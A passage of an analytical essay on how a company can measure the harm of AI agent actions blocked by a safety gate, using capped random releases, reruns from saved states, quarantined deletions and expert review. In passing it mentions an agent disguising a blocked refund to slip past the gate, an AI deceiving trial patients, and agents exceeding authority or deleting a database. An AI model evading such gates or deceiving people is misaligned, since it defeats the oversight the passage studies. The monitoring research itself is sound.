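Small attacks can warn of larger ones. Criminals with stolen card details often make a small purchase first to see whether the card works. If the holdout released such a purchase, the company might discover the attack before it lost much money. It would learn less from an attacker who used a different method for large thefts, or who knew about the $200 limit and avoided small actions.

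Results from attacks also don't carry over easily to ordinary use. Apollo Research, a UK safety organisation, tested auto mode with synthetic attacks. After Anthropic strengthened the gate, the share it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in real use, because the attacks were designed to find weaknesses. Conversely, a gate that misses few ordinary mistakes might miss many attacks by someone who has studied it.

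### Christiano's low-stakes setting

In *Low stakes alignment*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes a situation in which transfer is hardly needed. He calls a situation low-stakes if any small set of decisions matters little, so that what is important is average behaviour over a period much longer than the time it takes to collect new data and retrain the system.

In this situation, developers don't have to predict every problem. If users start making unfamiliar requests, the system may handle them badly until the developers train it on them. The mistakes in the meantime are tolerable because each one is small.

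Christiano also gives a formal version. Let *ρ* be the largest difference that a single decision can make, *k* the delay before the system can learn from a decision, measured in decisions, and *T* the total number of decisions. The aim is for the system's total result to fall short of a perfectly aligned system's by no more than an amount proportional to:

*ρ* × *k* × √*T*

If the number of decisions quadruples, this allowance only doubles, so the average shortfall per decision halves and becomes very small with enough decisions. Mathematicians can prove bounds of this kind for some simple learning problems. Christiano expects something similar to hold for neural networks but does not have a proof.

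The product *ρk* is roughly the damage that can happen before the system learns from it. The example company releases 240 actions a month, each with a worst plausible harm of $200. If a problem takes two months to surface, the company will have released about 480 more actions by then, which could cause up to $96,000 in harm. That would be expensive, but the company could survive it and correct the problem before continuing.

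If one of the agent's actions could permanently destroy the company's customer database, a single decision could ruin the business before any retraining could happen. The formula still produces a number, but it is larger than the value of everything the company owns, so it gives no protection.

The caps and the reversibility rule create something close to Christiano's low-stakes setting, so it is reasonable to learn from experience with the actions they allow. The actions they exclude are outside that setting. Christiano treats catastrophes as a separate part of the alignment problem and says it is less clear how to define that part.

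He also warns that low stakes do not guarantee safety, because a situation could deteriorate through thousands of changes that people do not understand, even if each one matters little. His definition of low stakes requires that AI systems cannot quickly corrupt their own training. A deployer should therefore never release an action that could alter the gate, the logs or the retraining data, however small it looks.

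### Weil's price on uninsurable risk

Ordinary damages cannot make a company pay for a catastrophe that bankrupts it or destroys the legal system. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Gabriel Weil argues that courts should charge for such risks in advance, by adding punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller, related harm that the company can pay for.

One of his examples is an AI system that runs a clinical trial and can't recruit enough people honestly. It deceives or coerces some patients into taking part, and they become ill and sue. The harm is limited, but it shows that the company deployed a system that would deceive people, and a similar system might have done something much worse.

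*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives Weil's formula for the amount that each injured person would receive:

*S* = *N* × (*C*ₚ ÷ *C*ₜ) × (*E*ₚ ÷ *E*ₐ)

*N* is the expected harm from the uninsurable risk. *C*ₚ is this person's ordinary compensation, and *C*ₜ is the total compensable harm expected from the company's conduct. *E*ₚ measures how much precautions against this person's injury would also reduce the uninsurable risk, and *E*ₐ is the average of that measure across all the compensable harms.

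Suppose a system creates a one in 10,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, so *N* is $1 billion. Somebody suffers a $200,000 loss, out of $10 million in expected compensable harm. If *E*ₚ is half the average, the punitive damages are:

$1 billion × 2% × 0.5 = $10 million

If precautions against the person's injury would do nothing to reduce the risk of catastrophe, *E*ₚ is zero and so are the punitive damages. The proposal therefore treats a small harm as a sign of a large one only when the same precautions would reduce the risk of both.

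Most mistaken refunds would fail this test, because a clearer refund policy might prevent them but would not stop an agent from destroying a power grid. It would be different if the agent disguised a blocked refund to get it past the gate, because precautions against that evasion might also prevent far more serious ones. The company should therefore record how the agent behaved as well as how much money was lost, since a $20 loss caused by deception may matter more than a $200 loss caused by a misunderstanding.

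Estimating how well small harms predict irreversible ones would be difficult. Trout, in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), objects that harms correlated with uninsurable risks may be hard to find, and that punitive damages would send companies a noisy signal about what to fix. If the risks companies create can be priced accurately, Trout prefers a government scheme that would charge companies for them.

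Weil accepts that his proposal would work poorly for catastrophes that are unlikely to give any warning, and repeats the point in a post for the Institute for Law & AI. He also acknowledges that companies might try to eliminate the small harms that lead to lawsuits without reducing the catastrophic risk, much as the heart drugs eliminated extra beats. To counter this, he would give *E*ₚ heavy weight in the formula.

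### A prediction test inside the cap

The example company can test, over a limited range, whether smaller harms predict larger ones without allowing actions more dangerous than those it already allows. It would divide its eligible actions into a lower band, with a worst plausible harm of up to $100, and an upper band, from $100 to $200. It would then use the lower band's results to predict the upper band's harm rate before anyone analysed the upper band's results.

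Suppose 8,000 of the 12,000 monthly eligible actions are in the lower band and 4,000 are in the upper one. With a 2% release probability, six months would produce 960 releases in the lower band and 480 in the upper. If 115 of the lower-band releases were harmful, the rate would be 12%. The company would predict the same rate for the upper band, with a margin of:

1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88 × (1/960 + 1/480)) ≈ 0.036

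The expected share of harmful upper-band releases would therefore be 8.4% to 15.6%, or 41 to 74 of the 480. After only one month, the margin would be nearly nine percentage points, so almost any plausible result would count as a success.

Staff would still have to check and repair the upper-band actions promptly, but they could record the results without showing them to the people making the prediction. The company should write down the prediction, the margin and the definition of harm in advance, so that nobody can adjust them afterwards.

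It should also compare similar actions. If the lower band were mostly refunds and the upper band mostly supplier orders, a difference in harm rates might come from the type of action rather than its severity. Separate predictions for refunds and orders would solve this but would need more data.

Suppose 90 of the 480 upper-band releases, or 19%, proved harmful. The company could not justify applying the 12% rate to its excluded actions, because that rate didn't hold even for slightly more severe actions than those it was measured on. The same would be true if only 25, or 5%, proved harmful, since that would also show that the harm rate changes with severity.

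If small harms fail to predict larger ones, the company might find the reason in its records. It could check whether the larger harms had different causes, whether the gate's confidence had been lower for them, whether the agent had tried harder to get them through, and whether users had given clearer instructions. Each finding would cast doubt on a different premise. Any explanation would still be a hypothesis to test over the next six months, because a company that searches enough records will usually find some difference.

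A successful prediction would be weaker evidence than a failed one. If the true rate in the upper band were 18%, the test would detect the difference from the prediction nearly nine times in ten, but if the true rate were 14%, it would usually miss the difference. Missing a difference that small could matter for much larger harms. If the rate kept rising by two percentage points each time the worst plausible harm doubled, it would reach about 40% for $2 million actions, because going from $200 to $2 million takes about 13 doublings.

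Success could justify raising the cap a little, say to $400, if the company could afford the losses and its customers agreed. The company could then repeat the test on actions between the old cap and the new one. Each increase would extend the evidence slightly, as long as the larger actions still met the other eligibility rules.

No number of these steps would reach irreversible actions, because everything in both bands has to be reversible. The company could learn how the harm rate changes with severity, but not how it changes when nobody can undo the action. People may be less careful when they know they can undo an action, or they may save the undo for the cases that worry them. A sample with no irreversible actions can't show whether either is true.

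The company could make a narrow exception for irreversible actions that are almost harmless, such as routine messages to employees who have agreed to receive them. This would show whether agents make more mistakes when they cannot undo an action. But a confusing message to a colleague differs from a permanently deleted database in almost every other way, including who might want to cause it and how much anyone would lose.

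## Learning about irreversible actions without carrying them out

The example company never releases an irreversible action, so it has to learn about these actions in other ways, each of which relies on a different assumption. It could test whether people and gates stop a dangerous command that cannot run, try the action on a copy of its systems, delay the action's permanent effect, or ask experts what would have happened.

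| Method | What the company observes | What it has to assume |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Swapped prompt | Whether a person or a gate stops a dangerous command | Planted commands resemble those that agents really propose |
| Rerun from a saved state | What the action does to a copy of the company's systems | The original systems, and the people who use them, would react in the same way |
| Delayed effect | What happens while somebody can still cancel the action | Any harm would appear before the delay ends |
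| Expert review | What informed people think would have happened | Their judgments are accurate |

### Commands that cannot run

For Anthropic's experiment, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it.

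Testers refused the dangerous commands 143 times (13.6%), while auto mode's classifier blocked the same commands 937 times (89%). The classifier blocked 800 that a tester had approved, and testers refused only six that the classifier allowed. Testers also became less likely to refuse dangerous commands during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests. People may be more careful with their own code than in a test environment where they have nothing to lose.

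This experiment measures the detection of dangerous commands, not the harm they would cause. The researchers chose the commands because they were dangerous, but the example company does not know which of its blocked actions were dangerous. Even if its gate caught exactly 89% of dangerous commands, the company would not know how many of its 8,000 excluded actions were dangerous or how much harm they would have done.

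The detection rate also depends on which commands the researchers choose, and obviously dangerous ones are a poor test of whether the classifier can judge what a user has agreed to. In Anthropic's March test, the classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside, compared with 17% of the real cases in which agents had exceeded their authority. In most of the misses the engineers examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user might have asked the agent to tidy up a proposed code change without giving it permission to overwrite the project's history.

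The big advantage of swapped prompts is that they need no cap on severity. The company could safely plant a command to delete its entire customer database. It would learn most by adapting commands from its own block log and mixing in harmless ones that look similar, so it can measure false alarms as well as misses.

### Rerunning an episode from a saved state

Zhao and colleagues designed their AGENT-RISK method for deployers who want to know what a new gate would do before they switch it on. The method starts with the log of an agent whose calls all ran.

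Their toy example is an episode (one recorded run) with four steps. A monitoring model scores the risk of each step as 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30. The proposed gate acts on any score above 0.94, so it would first step in at the third step. Until then, the episode would have gone exactly as the log shows. What the deployer can learn about the rest depends on the gate:

- **The gate never steps in.** If every score had been below 0.94, the logged outcome would still hold.
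- **The gate ends the episode.** The deployer has to declare what a stopped episode is worth, because the log contains none. Zhao and colleagues count it as a failed task with no further harm. Any harm from the first two steps still counts.
- **The gate refuses the call but lets the agent continue.** The log contains no refusals, so nobody can read from it what the agent would do next. The deployer can look for similar logged cases, accept a range of possible results, or rerun the rest of the episode.

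For a rerun, the deployer restores a saved copy of the system from just before the refused call, tells the agent about the refusal, and lets it continue.

Zhao and colleagues tested this on 7,200 episodes of an agent working in a sandbox. Their software saved a copy of the sandbox before every step with a raised risk score, for a total of 16,456 copies. They then predicted the harm rates under their two gates that allow retries, and ran both gates live to check the predictions.

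For the stricter gate, the sum went as follows. The gate would not have stepped in during 4,271 episodes, of which 387 were harmful. In 92 episodes it would have refused only the last step, leaving nothing to rerun, and 23 of those had already caused harm. The researchers reran the other 2,837 from the saved copies, and 730 caused harm. The predicted harm rate was therefore:

(387 + 23 + 730) ÷ 7,200 ≈ 15.8%

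| Gate | Possible harm rates from the log alone | Prediction with reruns | Live result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More lenient | 24.4% to 34.5% | 27.9% | 28.8% |
| Stricter | 10.0% to 45.1% | 15.8% | 16.5% |

The researchers had decided in advance to approve a gate only if they were confident that at most 25% of episodes would be harmful and at least 37% would succeed. They could not decide on either gate from the log alone. With the reruns, they approved the stricter gate and rejected the lenient one, and the live results led to the same decisions.

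The reruns took 31,706 calls to the agent, about half as many as a live test just large enough to reach both decisions reliably. But the reruns need a log, and recording it took another 102,779 calls. For a deployer without a log, the live test would have taken fewer than half as many calls as the recording and reruns together.

### Running a blocked action in a copy

The example company would use reruns in the opposite direction, to learn what would have happened if its gate had not blocked an action. It could restore a copy of the state from just before the block, let the action run in the copy and watch what the agent does next. This works even for a permanent deletion, because the company can throw the copy away. Zhao and colleagues tested adding a gate, so their accuracy figures may not apply here.

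A copy also lets the company see what happens both when an action is allowed and when it is blocked, whereas a random draw shows only one of these outcomes for each action. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) use a similar comparison to test how well AI models diagnose agents' mistakes in a simulated online shop. They restore the shop to its state before a chosen step, replace the agent's action with the model's suggestion and let the agent finish the task five times. They then do the same with the agent's original action and subtract its success rate from that of the suggestion. Without this subtraction, the model would get credit whenever the agent happened to do better on a second try.

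The company could run each blocked action several times as if released and several times as if blocked. But some episodes end differently each time. Canale and Soulis kept only 103 of 143 candidate runs because the rest were not stable enough. Excluding unstable runs is sensible for a benchmark, but a company that did the same might miss some of the most dangerous cases.

Testing in an incomplete copy can produce misleading results. In one of Zhao and colleagues' tests, a second agent took over a workspace that a first agent had already changed, and it broke the policy in 11.5% of 1,600 episodes. When it did the same tasks in a clean workspace, the rate was 17.8%. Starting it from a saved copy of the first agent's workspace gave just under 12%, close to the true rate. The company therefore needs to save everything its agents share, including files, budgets and stored memories.

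Replaying logs also gave a wrong prediction once the agent was told about the gate. The gate stopped 153 of 400 episodes when the agent's instructions did not mention it and 181 when they did, so replaying logs from agents that did not know about it gave a figure about seven percentage points too low. Harm happened in ten episodes either way, so telling the agent changed its behaviour without making it measurably safer or more dangerous. Changing the model caused a bigger problem. A newer model did not reproduce any of 99 logged episodes, so the company could not assume that its old results would apply after an upgrade.

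A copy of the company's systems contains no customers or suppliers, which is its most serious limitation for testing irreversible actions. Deleting the order database in the copy might show that the checkout page stops working, but not how many customers would give up or whether one of them urgently needed an order. A message sent inside the copy reaches nobody, so the company would not learn how the recipient would use it. The company must also disconnect the copy from live services, or a simulated payment could become a real one.

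### Delaying the effect

Some irreversible actions become reversible if the software waits before making them final. With soft deletion, for example, an item disappears from normal use, but its owner can restore it for a set period.

The delay has to cover every route to the action. According to Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the hosting company Railway already had a 48-hour delay for deletions from its dashboard when an agent deleted PocketOS's database. Deletions through its programming interface, which the agent used, took effect at once. Railway says it has since added the same delay to the programming interface and now postpones the deletion of backups too. In an undated support thread, *Accidentally deleted production project + Postgres*, another customer, Subham, asked for a live project back and learned that the delay did not apply to deletions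 from the command line.

Delayed sending works similarly for messages. Safahi (2026) points out in *Build the Undo First* that some e-mail services hold a message for a few seconds so that the sender can cancel it. Agent systems can hold actions for longer. *CoAgent* refuses external mail and payments until every agent ahead in the queue has finished. *Cordon* (2026) puts a checkpoint before the irreversible effects of a whole task, not just a single call. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites evidence that holding external actions for checking reduces irreversible mistakes.

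Payments can wait in escrow until the buyer confirms that the goods have arrived.

These delays prevent harm well but differ in how much they reveal. A deleted file disappears immediately, so anyone who needs it will notice during the delay. A held e-mail has no effect on its recipient until it is sent, so the delay gives a person time to read it but doesn't show the company what sending it would have done.

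### A deletion that becomes a quarantine

Suppose the example company's agent proposes deleting 400 old supplier invoices to free up storage. The gate flags the action, and the company excludes it from the draw because the deletion would be permanent.

The company then changes the deletion tool so that, if the draw releases the action, the tool moves the invoices to a quarantine that neither the agent nor ordinary staff can open. The tool still returns its usual confirmation, so the agent carries on as if the files were gone. For 30 days, an administrator can restore them.

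The action now has to pass the same eligibility rules as any other. The company has rehearsed the restoration and confirmed that the quarantined files are complete, and no outsider has received them. Staff would notice a missing invoice by day 20, when they prepare the monthly accounts, and restoring it takes a day, which is well within the 30-day undo window. The worst plausible harm is that a bookkeeper wastes four hours looking for an invoice, which costs $100 at $25 an hour. The company also has to rule out anything worse, such as missing a tax deadline during those 30 days.

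If 900 of the 8,000 excluded actions qualified in this way each month, the eligible set would grow from 12,000 to 12,900. The $50,000 loss budget would then allow a release probability of at most:

$50,000 ÷ (12,900 × $200) ≈ 1.94%

At 1.9%, the company would release about 17 quarantined deletions a month, or roughly 100 in six months. If none of the 100 caused harm, it could conclude that the true harm rate was probably below 3%.

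But that rate would only cover harm from losing the files for 30 days. If an auditor asked for one of the invoices the following year, a real deletion would be a serious problem, and the quarantine would not have been long enough to reveal it. Keeping the files for a year would reveal more of this harm, but it would also use storage that the agent was trying to save.

Quarantine itself can also cause immediate harm. In Microsoft's identity management system, soft-deleted accounts and groups remain restorable for 30 days, but other services cannot use them in the meantime. Microsoft's *Recover from deletions* warns that deleting a group that controls access to an application can cause sudden, widespread disruption. The severity cap therefore has to cover all the harm that could occur before someone restores the item.

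After the 30 days, a person should decide whether to delete the files permanently. The agent must not be able to empty the quarantine early. Microsoft has added a similar protection that blocks the permanent deletion of identities for seven days (Pogorelec, 2026, *Microsoft Entra adds a seven-day safeguard against irreversible identity deletion*).

### Actions that staging does not suit

A disclosure cannot be usefully staged, because the harm begins when somebody reads the information. Staging also doesn't suit urgent actions, because the delay changes the result. An overheating machine may be damaged if it isn't shut down until tomorrow, and shares sold a day later may sell at a different price. If a customer has asked the company to erase their personal data, quarantining the data defeats the purpose.

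Escrow can change how other people behave. An honest supplier might wait for the money before sending anything, which would make a good order look like a failure. A fraudster might abandon the sale after learning that the buyer can still get the money back. The company would then see less fraud than with ordinary payments, and might wrongly conclude that its gate was too strict.

### Asking experts what would have happened

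Hospitals have long had to estimate the harm that mistakes would have done if nobody had caught them, which is close to the problem of judging an agent's blocked actions. Ranchon, Salles and colleagues studied a year of chemotherapy prescriptions at a French hospital in *Chemotherapeutic errors in hospitalised cancer patients* (2011). Staff found 449 errors and caught 436 of them before the patient received the drug.

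Pharmacists assessed the 191 intercepted prescriptions whose errors seemed to have no impact. For each of the other 138, two doctors independently read the prescription and the description of the error, and considered the patient's history and the drug's known effects. Each doctor then recorded the most likely injury, any treatment it would have needed and how long the patient would have stayed in hospital.

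The reviewers concluded that 81.4% of the intercepted prescriptions would have done no harm, about 13% would have caused temporary injury, 2.6% would have caused permanent injury, and 2.6% would have put the patient's life at risk. They estimated that between four and eight patients would have died. The doctors' agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.42 for lung patients to 0.75 for patients with blood diseases. Nobody could check these judgments against actual outcomes, because the prescriptions had been intercepted.

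Agreement can be much lower. In *Development of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Avoidability Assessment Tool*, six reviewers judged whether 50 harmful drug reactions had been avoidable, and their overall kappa was only 0.31.

Studies of AI agents also give mixed results. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.453 among people who reviewed the behaviour of computer-use agents. The reviewers had particular trouble judging whether something was truly harmful and what the user had intended. In *AgentBoundary* (2026), annotators gave identical risk scores to an agent's tool calls 91.5% of the time. Unlike kappa, this percentage is not corrected for chance agreement, so the two figures are not comparable. If 95% of calls were harmless, two people who guessed at random in those proportions would still agree about 90% of the time.

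There is also some evidence on accuracy. In *User-testing guidelines to improve the safety of intravenous medicines administration*, Jones, McGrogan and colleagues (2020) asked seven doctors, pharmacists and nurses to score the severity of errors from a simulation. The panel also scored 15 real errors with known outcomes (five minor, five moderate and five severe). Its average score fell in the right category for 13 of them. This is encouraging, but with so few cases the panel's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 60% to 98%.

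Reviewers are less useful if the company asks them only what could have happened. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system*, had panels look for actual harm from 368 potentially harmful prescribing errors at a children's hospital. The panels found evidence of harm from 40 of them (11%). Counting all 368 as injuries would have overstated the recorded harm ninefold. The original ratings may still have been right, because an error can be dangerous without injuring anyone, and medical records may omit some injuries.

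The example company should therefore ask reviewers to estimate the probability that an action would have caused harm and the likely cost. Reviewers would need to see the user's request, the proposed call and the state of the affected systems. They should make their estimates separately before discussing them, since one confident person can sway a group.

A language model could review far more cases, but the company should test the model without telling it how the cases ended. In Canale and Soulis' benchmark, GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best models at finding the mistake in a run it knew had failed, but it was the weakest of five at deciding whether to step in during a run whose outcome it didn't know.

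### Checking forecasts against released actions

Unlike the French hospital, the company would have real outcomes, from the pass-through holdout, to compare with its reviewers' forecasts. Reviewers would forecast the outcomes of a random mixture of irreversible actions and actions eligible for release, without knowing which had run. The company would then use any errors in the forecasts for released actions to correct the forecasts for irreversible ones.

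Suppose reviewers forecast the outcomes of six months of releases, with a simple verdict of "harmful" or "harmless" for each:

| Reviewers' verdict | Released actions | Actions that caused harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful | 360 | 144 (40%) |
| Harmless | 1,080 | 36 (3.3%) |
| Total | 1,440 | 180 (12.5%) |

The reviewers were too pessimistic. They expected harm from 25% of the actions, twice the true figure.

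Now suppose that 5,000 of the 8,000 excluded actions each month are irreversible. The reviewers judge a random 500 of these and call 200 of them harmful. At face value, that implies 2,000 harms a month. The company can correct this by applying the 40% and 3.3% from the table:

(200 × 40% + 300 × 3.3%) ÷ 500 ≈ 18%

The corrected estimate is 900 harms a month, with a margin of sampling error of about 130. Without the reviewers, the company would have known only that the number was between 0 and 5,000.

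This correction assumes that a verdict of "harmful" is right 40% of the time for irreversible actions too. But the company could just as easily assume that the reviewers' error rates stay the same. They recognised 144 of the 180 harmful releases (80%) and wrongly condemned 216 of the 1,260 harmless ones (17.1%). If *h* is the true share of harmful irreversible actions, then:

80% × *h* + 17.1% × (1 − *h*) = 40%

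This gives an *h* of about 36%, or 1,800 harms a month, twice as many as the first correction gives. A larger sample would not resolve the disagreement, because both estimates use the same data and differ only in the assumption about what carries over.

The second assumption seems better if irreversible actions are harmful more often and the reviewers judge them as well as they judge other actions. A "harmful" verdict is then more likely to be right, just as a gate's flag is. But reviewers may be quicker to condemn a permanent deletion because it sounds alarming. If they wrongly condemned 30% of the harmless irreversible actions instead of 17.1%, the estimate would fall to 1,000 harms a month.

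The company can test both assumptions within the holdout by comparing refunds with supplier orders. Suppose 8% of released refunds and 20% of released orders cause harm, and reviewers miss harmful actions and judge harmless ones harmful at the same rates for both. About 29% of the refunds they judged harmful would actually be harmful, compared with 54% of the orders. That pattern would favour the second correction, but it would not prove that reviewers are equally good at judging irreversible actions, so that transfer assumption would remain.

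Reruns can go through the same check. In all four of Zhao and colleagues' comparisons between reruns and live gates that allow retries, the live harm rate was higher by 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points. The example company's gap would probably be larger. If its reruns predicted that 9% of the released actions would cause harm and 12.5% did, the 3.5-point difference might come from customers and suppliers who were not in the copy. Adding 3.5 points to the prediction for irreversible actions would be a reasonable start, but probably too little if those actions affect more people.

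Reviewers' estimates of the size of a harm are harder to calibrate than their estimates of its frequency. Since released actions should do no more than $200 of harm, the company cannot use them to find out whether an estimate of $1 million is realistic. It could instead give reviewers records of past disasters with the endings removed, much as Jones and colleagues did with their 15 known cases. The set would also need to include alarming actions that turned out to be harmless, or reviewers could score perfectly by predicting a disaster every time.

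The company also has real outcomes for irreversible actions, because its gate will have allowed many harmless ones and, by mistake, a few dangerous ones. Reviewers could judge a sample of these without knowing the outcomes. The gate classified these actions as safe, so they are not typical of the ones it blocks and are probably harmful less often. But comparing the reviewers' judgments with the outcomes would show whether reviewers who judge refunds well can also judge permanent deletions.
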